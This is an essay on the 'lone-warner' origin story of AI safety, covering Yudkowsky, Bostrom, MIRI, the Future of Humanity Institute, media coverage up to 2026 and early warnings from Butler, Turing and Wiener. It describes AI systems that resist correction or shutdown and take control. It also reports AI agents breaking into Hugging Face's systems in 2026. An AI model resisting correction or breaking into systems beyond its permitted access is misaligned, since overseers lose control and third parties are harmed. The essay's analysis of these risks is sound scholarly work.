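# The lone-warner origin story in AI safety

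## The people, organisations and dates behind the story

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Around 2000, a handful of people worked on it. The field has since grown into the AI safety community, a network of researchers, writers, funders and organisations with members inside the leading AI companies and some governments.

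People in AI safety often tell the same story about how the field began. A few writers saw the danger early, mainstream researchers laughed at them, and then the technology arrived and proved them right. Those who tell this lone-warner story usually conclude that people should listen to those writers now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford, appear in nearly every version of the story. Nate Soares, a former software engineer who is now Yudkowsky's co-author, appears in later versions.

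### What they were worried about

The core worry is that a very capable machine could have a goal its makers did not intend. Engineers give a machine a goal either by writing it down or by rewarding behaviour they like during training, and what they specify can differ from what they want. In a weak system, engineers notice the odd behaviour and fix it. A much more capable system could pursue its goal in ways nobody foresaw. It might also resist being fixed, since being switched off or reprogrammed would stop it from reaching its current goal.

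Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. It uses whatever material it can get, without any malice towards people. The example first appeared in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

The example depends on two claims that Bostrom defended in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The second is that some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost any goal, so machines built for quite different purposes could end up doing similar dangerous things. Someone who thinks that a truly intelligent mind would see what is right and act on it, as Yudkowsky roughly did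 at first, has much less reason to worry.

Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky earlier called this goal "Friendly AI". He and Soares trace the phrase "alignment problem" to a 2014 paper they wrote with two colleagues about how to build a machine that accepts correction.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, not just at one such as chess. One possible route to it is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, suggesting that a machine better than people at designing machines would build a better designer, which would build a better one again. Whether this process would accelerate depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and people in the field disagree about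 that. A slow rise would leave time to notice and correct mistakes, but people might get only one attempt if it were fast.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 paper. By his definition, a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could eventually rebuild, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might be one, even if it killed far fewer.

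### The two institutes

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college. At twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also funded it, on 27 July 2000. ("Singularity" is a futurists' word for the point at which machine intelligence advances beyond humans' ability to predict what comes next.) In 2013 the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders first meant to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and the institute turned to the dangers only around 2003.

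In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, described a compromise that he and Yudkowsky had reached over the mission statement. It still allowed the institute to create a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals" if that proved necessary. Muehlhauser hoped it would not, and remarked that few people gave a non-profit much chance of building one first.

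MIRI has changed its approach several times. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear reasoning. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, its term for mathematical work on how an idealised reasoning machine would make decisions. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Since 2023 the institute has put policy and public communication first, and wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

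Soares worked as an engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined, according to his MIRI staff biography, *Nate Soares*. He was the main author of the institute's 2015 research agenda, became executive director the same year and is now its president. Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, he belongs to a second generation, who entered the field when it already had an organisation and a literature.

Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, completed a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. The university initially set it up for three years, but it lasted nineteen. Its philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on what they called big-picture questions for civilisation, including AI, pandemics, human enhancement, the search for extraterrestrial life and how to act under moral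 uncertainty.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed growing administrative obstacles within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute also claimed that topics which once barely survived at the edge of one philosophy department are now worked on at AI companies and government agencies. This is the institute's own account of its legacy, though the topics have certainly spread.

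### Rationalists and effective altruists

Two social movements supplied many of AI safety's early members and much of its early funding. Outsiders often conflate them with the field, understandably, since many people belong to all three.

The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. In 2006 he began posting on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and others, and in February 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could contribute. His long series of essays, known as the Sequences, gave readers a common vocabulary drawn from probability theory and the psychology of bias. Activity fell in 2015 and 2016, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* acknowledges, until a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017. It remains a central place for argument about AI risk.

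On an earlier mailing list, Yudkowsky had grown exasperated with people who, in his view, could not reason properly, and he had tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. He then worked directly on AI safety but made less progress than he wanted. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, a community-written wiki page, he turned to teaching rationality because he thought the research required it and because he hoped to find and train researchers. MIRI's own history is consistent with this, as it lists the rationality community among the things MIRI was trying to establish in those years. LessWrong was therefore partly intended to recruit researchers, although many of its readers came for the essays on reasoning and never worked on AI.

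Many early members of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, cared chiefly about global poverty. They asked which charity saves the most lives per dollar and how much a person in a rich country ought to give. But the movement had close links with Bostrom's institute from early on. Toby Ord, who founded the giving pledge Giving What We Can, was a researcher there, and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared its office.

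Getting from malaria nets to superintelligence takes an argument, and Muehlhauser set one out in 2013, drawing on the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Humanity could survive for billions of years, so most of the good or harm that anyone can do lies in the far future. Beckstead suggested a version in steps, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
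2. That future depends on how machine intelligence develops far more than on anything else.
3. So there is a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising project of that kind.
5. So there is a strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser compared the situation to launching a probe towards distant stars that nobody will be able to reach again, so that only what goes into the probe can affect them. He also thought the fourth step was the most doubtful and the least examined. Forecasting, strategy research or better science might do more for the outcome. A reader could also reject the moral assumptions behind the first step, as many effective altruists did, and they still put health or animal welfare first.

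Enough of them accepted some version of the argument to change how the field was funded. In its first decade AI safety had relied on a few technology investors, notably Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. By July 2022 it had given over $14.7 million to MIRI (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*) and over $20 million to Bostrom's institute (EA Forum, *Future of Humanity Institute*). It also made grants well outside the founders' circle, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to CSET, a new security-policy centre, in 2019 (Timelines Wiki).

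Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in June 2015, and MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) presented his move as a useful exchange between groups with a common outlook. Still, as the field has grown, many researchers have worked on AI safety without belonging to either movement.

### The dates, 2012 to 2026

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had its breakthrough in the autumn of 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. Their network had an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years, most AI research used deep learning.

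Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gathered a decade of argument about how a machine might exceed human intelligence and why its makers might fail to control it. The book introduced the subject to readers who had never heard of LessWrong. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking spoke publicly about the danger that year. OpenAI launched in 2015, with Musk and Sam Altman among its backers, and in 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started a rival company, Anthropic. Both companies set out to build advanced AI and said they wanted to make it safe.

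By then Yudkowsky had more or less given up on a technical solution. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI would now aim for "death with dignity". A TIME profile of him (2023) said this was not an April Fools' joke.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a publicly available chatbot, and Google, Microsoft and others rushed to release competing products. Over the following months, the argument about extinction reached a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky thought a pause was too weak. In *TIME*, he called for a complete halt and said governments should enforce it with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. He told the magazine that he had "expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void", but that people had listened.

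The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. The signers declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and hundreds of others. In November, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries signed a joint declaration.

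Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public alarm rose again that summer and autumn. In September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. The Associated Press reported that the two men briefed the United Nations Security Council later that month on the risks of the technology their companies were building.

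## What the story claims and who tells it

The lone-warner story claims that a few people were alone in warning about advanced AI, that mainstream researchers mocked them, that events have proved them right, and that people should therefore listen to them now.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. A person can be alone and wrong, or be mocked for one idea and right about another. The last claim, unlike the others, is advice. It follows from them only if people who were right about one thing are more likely to be right about the next. People who tell the story often switch between saying that people do listen to the early warners, which anyone can check, and saying that people should.

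"Vindicated" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky's main prediction is that superintelligence would kill everyone, so no one would survive to confirm it. Anyone who calls him vindicated today must mean a smaller claim, perhaps that AI would become very capable or that AI systems would sometimes escape their makers' control. Those claims need different evidence, and many tellers don't specify which one they mean.

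Few people tell the whole story at once. Readers piece it together from interviews, newspaper profiles, newsletters and apologies by former sceptics. The parts each person tells depend a good deal on their own position.

### The warners on themselves

Yudkowsky himself supplied the phrase that best fits the story, "tiny voice shouting into the void," in a 2023 interview with TIME. He was recalling how he had expected one audience to react when he appeared that February on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. Instead, the hosts were open to what he had to say, so he went on more podcasts and gave a TED talk, and his call for a halt came up at a White House press briefing.

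The remark also doesn't describe the previous twenty years, when he had an institute, donors and a forum full of readers. In it, he didn't complain of mockery or claim that events had proved him right. He still put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 99 per cent.

The central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, like the title. It includes no history, and a reader can judge it without knowing who wrote it or how long ago they started worrying about AI.

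Yudkowsky came closer to the story when a New York Times reporter pressed him around the time the book appeared. In DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, an Indian reprint of the resulting profile from September 2025, the reporter asked whether progress in understanding how AI models work internally had changed his mind. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the last 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. He was claiming that the theory had survived, which is weaker than claiming that events had confirmed it. His answer also suggests that he was never waiting for events to settle the matter.

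The reporter also asked whether he should worry more about present harms, such as job losses and chatbot users who fall into delusions. Yudkowsky answered by citing Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. He thought nobody should have told Szilard to spend his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers of the 1920s who developed radiation poisoning from painting watch dials. This is reasonable as an argument about priorities, but it also casts Yudkowsky as the man who saw the danger first. Readers already know that Szilard's bomb worked, but not yet how Yudkowsky's prediction will turn out.

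Yudkowsky may have seen himself as uniquely able to build advanced AI before he began warning about it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met him as a teenager, told the reporter that Yudkowsky "seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough" to create an AI that could do everything the human brain can. This is one man's memory of a teenager, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

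### Followers

People who took up the warning later tend to tell the story in the plural and the present tense. Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the rationalist community who writes a widely read AI newsletter, opened one instalment in autumn 2026 with "Those who know keep warning us about AI risks. People are listening." By calling them "those who know", he presents the people giving the warning as authorities before he makes any argument.

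The following evidence, from Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, is mostly about the size and mood of the audience. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, became worried about extinction as a direct result of reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but a recent meeting with one representative grew until about six had come through the room, asking how much time was left and what to do.

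Mowshowitz also passed on figures from the pollster David Shor. Some 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet they ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. So people are listening more than they did, though most voters still care more about other issues. Neither figure is evidence for or against the warners' claims, since a bad book can also persuade a politician.

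### Converts

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to an effective altruism conference. He thought of the movement as people who bought malaria nets and campaigned for cage-free eggs, but most of the attendees he talked to wanted to discuss AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for the poorest people and for animals.

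Eleven years later, Matthews (2026) wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". This is the fullest public statement so far by a former sceptic that the early warners were right. Matthews discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the field he once criticised. The job gives him a stake in the question, though it is no reason to think him insincere.

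Matthews concedes less than the title suggests. He writes that the AI people were right to be open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important, would probably improve quickly, and had a significant chance of transforming society, and that he was wrong to dismiss that possibility. They had this openness in common, along with the belief that helping society adapt was among the most important things a person could do with a career. He points out that they never agreed on an exact estimate of the danger. He denies that his mistake was failing to share such an estimate, and he concedes nothing about the probability that AI will kill everyone.

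Matthews's cast is also somewhat unusual. Bostrom and Soares appear as speakers on a panel with Elon Musk and the eminent computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yudkowsky is not named. Matthews most admires the judgement of three people he met in the crowd. Chris Olah later helped found Anthropic and the study of what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time in 2015. Matthews says that their bet on AI paid off, which is true in the sense that both they and the technology became important, but this doesn't settle whether AI is as dangerous as some of their friends feared.

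Matthews attributes his error partly to a rule of thumb. Only a small community was worried, and he assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would have reacted if the danger were real. He has since concluded that those institutions predict the future less well than he thought, or have less reason to try. This is probably the most useful part of the essay, because it applies well beyond AI. But it supports only the modest lesson that the silence of mainstream institutions is weak evidence against a risk, not that it is evidence for one.

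Then the claim grows. Matthews writes that he now trusts "this specific community" much more, and describes its members as people who were "predicting transformative AI and associated dangers over a decade ago". Earlier in the essay they had been open to a possibility; now they have predicted something. He admits that trusting them as a group is a blunt rule, and he supports it with some forecasts:

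- At the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the effective altruist and AI risk milieu, made predictions about AI in 2025. Matthews rates them as very accurate, except that they mostly underestimated the companies' revenue.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion, so Aschenbrenner was a fifth to a quarter too low.

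These forecasts were good, and their errors were underestimates. But they date from 2024, when ChatGPT was already two years old, and they concern revenue, investment and technical progress a year or two ahead. They are evidence that some people in this community understand the AI industry well. They are much weaker evidence about whether people in 2015 had good grounds for their beliefs, and almost no evidence about extinction. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists with whom the teenage Yudkowsky spent time online, as a case where the same sort of speculation went badly wrong.

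Matthews ends with mild advice. He is now extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He borrows an example from the writer Keith Gessen about Edward Keenan, a historian who thought the Bolshevik Revolution mattered far less than the collectivisation of farming. Colleagues might call Keenan crazy, but nobody would have called him a fool. Matthews wants AI predictions to get the same hearing. It would be odd to object to that, but it is very different from doing what Yudkowsky recommends.

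Other converts have partly changed their minds too. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, used to argue for putting AI's immediate harms first, and doubted that the field would ever build systems that could damage civilisation by themselves. He told the Washington Post in September 2026 that reasoning models, and then agents that can operate a computer, had made him less confident in that view. He expects that rogue agents could cause havoc within a year or two, but extinction still seems to him too big a leap.

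henryaj, an early effective altruist who joined the movement around 2013, answered Matthews in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* by raising the possibility that being right did harm. The history offers some support for this. According to the profile in DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became the company's first major investor. Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". If the warnings helped start the race that the warners feared, they could have been right about the technology and still have been poor guides to what to do about it.

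### Journalists

The same profile tells more of the lone-warner story than most, but its reporter did not believe the story's main claim. He wrote that Yudkowsky was "among the first to warn" of the risks and that some people dismissed him as an extremist or a crank. He estimated the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent and saw essentially no prospect of an international treaty. He allowed that Yudkowsky and Soares had been thinking about the subject for far longer than most people and maybe deserved some credit for stating their views openly. He also said that, without some obvious catastrophe, AI's benefits would seem too obvious and its risks too abstract for anyone to stop it.

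Ten months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it changed how journalists wrote about the people who had been worried. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times piece from August, the writer recalls meeting Soares in May. Soares was baffled that so few journalists were covering the danger of superintelligence. The writer remembered the conversation but did not write about it, because mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. According to the version in DT Next, the writer began thinking more about Soares's argument after the break-in and finally wrote the article. In this account, the journalist listened politely and then turned to other subjects, which people with unusual warnings may well experience more often than mockery.

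In August 2026, Robert Hart reported in *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*, published in The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, that several safety researchers felt "a degree of vindication" at having something visceral to point to. The incidents resembled the loss of control that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described, but Hart noted that none did serious harm and that many of the breaches were mundane, since safeguards had been lowered for testing and supposedly secure environments were not secure.

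Hart also gave the critics' argument that talk of runaway AI distracted people from harms already happening, such as discrimination, misinformation and faked sexual images. Someone who held that view in 2020 was making a judgement about priorities, and could have done so without laughing at anyone.

A month later a Washington Post article told the story through one man, Evan Hubinger. La Nación published it in Spanish as *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), and the full headline means "For years they warned that AI could kill all humans. Now people are listening to them." In the summer of 2022 Hubinger was three years out of university and working for a little-known non-profit. He told a small gathering in Berkeley that an AI might kill people once it believed it could, and hardly anyone noticed. In September 2026 he posted much the same warning online,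 putting the probability at over 10 per cent within a decade, and tens of millions of people saw it. By then he led a team at Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars.

The headline presents the story as a reversal of fortune, but the article also gives a more gradual explanation. Over the previous decade, wealthy technology donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into academic grants, non-profits and fellowships, which spread AI safety ideas among people at universities, in government and in the media. Hubinger's 2022 audience was on one of these fellowships. His warning reached more people in 2026 partly because AI agents had done alarming things, and partly because his community had spent ten years and a great deal of money getting into a position to be heard. The Post also found people who resisted the conclusion. Sara Hooker,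 a former Google DeepMind researcher, asked where Hubinger's 10 per cent came from. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the movement's foresight about technology but warned against extending it to more speculative predictions.

The subtitle of The Verge's *Inside the suddenly explosive world of AI safety* (2026) is "Researchers warned AI would go rogue. This is only the beginning." *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, goes further and advises readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. The word "deniers" comes from arguments about climate change, where it describes people who reject a large body of settled research. No comparable body of research exists on whether AI will cause extinction.

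### Eight texts against the four claims

The table compares eight of these texts with the four claims. The texts are few and were chosen because they bear on the story, so the pattern is only suggestive.

| Text | Alone | Mocked | Vindicated | To be heard now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, interview, 2023 | He expected to be | No | No | People do listen |
| DT Next, Times profile, 2025 | Partly: "among the first" | Yes: "a crank" | No | Partly: some credit for candour |
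| Matthews, 2026 | Partly: a small community | Partly: he dismissed them | Yes, on AI's importance and speed | Yes |
| The Star, opening of Times piece, August 2026 | Partly: few journalists covered it | No: the writer passed over it | Partly | Yes, on reflection |
| The Stepback, August 2026 | No | Partly: critics called it speculative | Partly, on loss of control | Partly: more oversight |
| La Nación, Post story, September 2026 | Partly: a marginal community | No: people ignored them | Partly, on technology | People do listen |
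| The Nation, title and opening, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mowshowitz, opening, autumn 2026 | No | No: lawmakers were hard to reach | Implied | Yes |

None of the eight makes all four claims without qualification. Matthews comes closest but hedges on two. Only the Times profile describes outright ridicule, while most of the others describe neglect or disagreement. Hardly anyone claims that one person was alone. The usual claim is that the group was small, and some people think it still is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a circle of non-profits that "remain a small world", in which two of the most prominent forecasters are married to each other.

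Every text that claims some vindication dates from 2026. ChatGPT made Yudkowsky famous, but in these examples journalists and former sceptics began to say he had a point only after agents could do skilled work or break into other people's computers.

### Stories that resemble it

The lone-warner story is easily confused with claims about who had an idea first. The Times reporter calls AI safety a field that Yudkowsky "more or less invented", and the journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes him as the godfather of the "doomer" camp. Yudkowsky could have taken all his ideas from I. J. Good and still have been alone in pressing them in 2005, or he could have invented them all and been applauded immediately. People in the field do argue about who came first. Yudkowsky maintains, for example, that Bostrom's paperclip machine rests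 on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas. But who came first doesn't affect whether anyone mocked them or whether they were right.

Unlike a lone warner, a whistleblower has seen something inside an organisation that outsiders can't, and people judge the story by the whistleblower's access and evidence. The early AI warners had no such access. As Matthews says of 2015, the argument had to rely on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, and anyone with patience could check the steps.

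Another story is one of gradual acceptance, in which a speculative topic acquires journals, posts and funding. The title of Burden's (2023) scholarly history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, outlines this story, and Bostrom's institute told a version of it when it closed. It can be told without mockers or a moment of vindication. It also fits much of the evidence in the Washington Post article, including the fellowships and the decade of donations, better than the article's headline does.

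### Two hard cases

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, appears constantly in tellings of the story, although he was hardly a marginal figure whom the mainstream ignored. He also came to the warning late, and began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI in 2023. Neuron Makers, an unsigned online history, suggests that he features so often because, when he spoke, the people who had been giving the same warning all along "suddenly had cover".

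He also has a separate underdog story. By the same account, he kept believing in neural networks through two long slumps in AI research, disguised the word "neural" in his papers to get them past hostile reviewers, and saw his programme first ridiculed and then vindicated. That vindication was about whether neural networks would work. It makes him an excellent judge of neural networks, but it doesn't support his views on extinction, which could not yet have been proved right. A person who changes their mind about AI's dangers gives a convert's account only if they also say that the early warners were right.

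Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, seems to fit the story better. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told NPR in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that he was worried because he had seen first-hand how fast the systems were improving.

But Coxon wasn't alone. Hubinger agreed with him within minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, and other researchers soon joined in. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50 per cent. Coxon doesn't seem to have been mocked into obscurity either, since lawmakers from both American parties responded to him. It was also too early for him to be vindicated, because he had warned of what could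 happen by the end of the decade and it was still 2026.

He was closer to a whistleblower, though an unusual one because his case did not depend on secrets. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that three public facts are enough to justify alarm: AI already surpasses people in important domains, companies are improving it rapidly, and nobody knows how to keep its behaviour reliably in line with human goals.

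According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Coxon had made the same point at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Leike's should have done at least as well if people had judged these warnings by the argument or the author's seniority, but the public mood had changed by the time Coxon posted.

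Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* nevertheless places Coxon, Hubinger and Irving in a much longer pattern of warnings but suggests that they were among the first to warn of an apocalypse within ten years. This suggestion is doubtful. The year before, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems exterminate humanity by the mid-2030s.

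### Origin myths and Whig history

Historians of science have studied similar stories. In 1974 the psychologist Franz Samelson examined the claim that the nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte had founded social psychology. Textbooks repeated this claim, largely on the authority of the American psychologist Gordon Allport. Samelson argued that Allport had read Comte selectively, and that choosing Comte as the field's founder made the social psychology of Allport's day look like the natural result of a long tradition. He called the account an origin myth, a story about a discipline's beginnings that helps legitimize its present form.

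The British historian Herbert Butterfield had attacked a broader habit in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), that of judging people of the past by whether they had helped to bring about the present. Historians who did this presented history as a contest between supporters and opponents of progress. Historians now use "Whig history" for any account that interprets the past in hindsight from the winning side's point of view.

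A Whig history of AI safety would sort the researchers of 2010 by whether they agreed with what AI safety people believe in 2026. It would group people who had little in common as "deniers". One researcher might have ignored the danger because she thought neural networks were a dead end, and another because he thought they would work and be easy to manage. Events have refuted the first much more clearly than the second.

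A story of gradual acceptance can be Whiggish as well, if its author treats every step as progress towards the discipline that exists today.

Samelson uses "myth" to describe what a story does for the people who tell it, and many parts of such a story may be true. Matthews did dismiss the AI people, and Hubinger did give his talk to a small room. The fact that AI safety people find the lone-warner story flattering is a poor reason to reject it. But an origin myth can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because of when it begins and whom it leaves out. Yudkowsky looks much more solitary in a history that starts with his institute in 2000 than in one that starts with Turing.

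## Warnings about intelligent machines before 2000

A true predecessor of Yudkowsky and Bostrom should have argued that machines will surpass humans, that humans will lose control as a result, and that somebody should do something about it. People told stories about creations that turn on their makers long before Turing or the first computer, but a standard loose enough to include Frankenstein would not help us judge whether Yudkowsky and Bostrom were alone.

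Someone who only expects machines to take over factory work fails the first part of this standard. An enthusiast who expects brilliant and obedient machines fails the second. Someone who foresees a takeover but is indifferent to it or welcomes it fails the third, because they are making a prediction without warning against it. The standard is crude because it ignores how good a person's reasons were and how long they kept warning, both of which matter.

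Much of the evidence against the claim that the warner was alone comes from inside AI safety. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, posted a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic AI from 1863 to 1993 on LessWrong, under the username lukeprog (*AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog 2012). He concluded that the ideas had grown and changed over many decades as people passed them on, rather than appearing all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men".

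### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler was an English writer living in New Zealand. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves because people keep and improve the useful designs. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would, over the ages, become the inferior race.

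Samuel Butler described a future in which people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat humans kindly because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He then called for "war to the death" against every machine, without exception. If readers thought this impossible, he added, that proved human servitude had already begun.

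Read literally, Butler passes all three parts, but it is hard to know how serious he was. He solemnly discussed the bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, and imagined a fertile union between two steam engines. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper with a quite different view, that machines are extensions of the human body. He was probably trying out ideas, which he developed in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Later writers on the subject read those chapters.

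Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the basic principles of computation, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted by lukeprog). He referred listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* and proposed no safeguard.

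He therefore meets the first two parts but not the third. The passage is only a few sentences long, but he was one of the founders of computing, and he made the prediction in a national radio talk almost half a century before Yudkowsky's institute existed.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave the fullest of the early arguments. He adapted it from a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December and published it in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals.

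Wiener disputed the common reassurance that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing can come out of it that they haven't put in. He pointed to existing checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer might eventually understand such a machine, but it could finish its task long before he did. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch is little help to someone who doesn't know when to use it.

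Wiener also thought a machine could grant a request as literally as the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A computer trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

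Wiener stated the alignment problem 43 years before Bostrom described his paperclip machine. Wiener's bottle factory closely resembles that machine and has the same fault, though it only bankrupts its owner.

Wiener is harder to judge on the first part. He expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, and he thought speed alone could make a machine dangerous. But he also compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient. He argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible, so each improvement in machines would bring Butler's catastrophe nearer. As a general remedy, he wanted understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and scientists to stop assuming that faster progress is always better.

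Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on the website Today in Science History, includes the core of his answer. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

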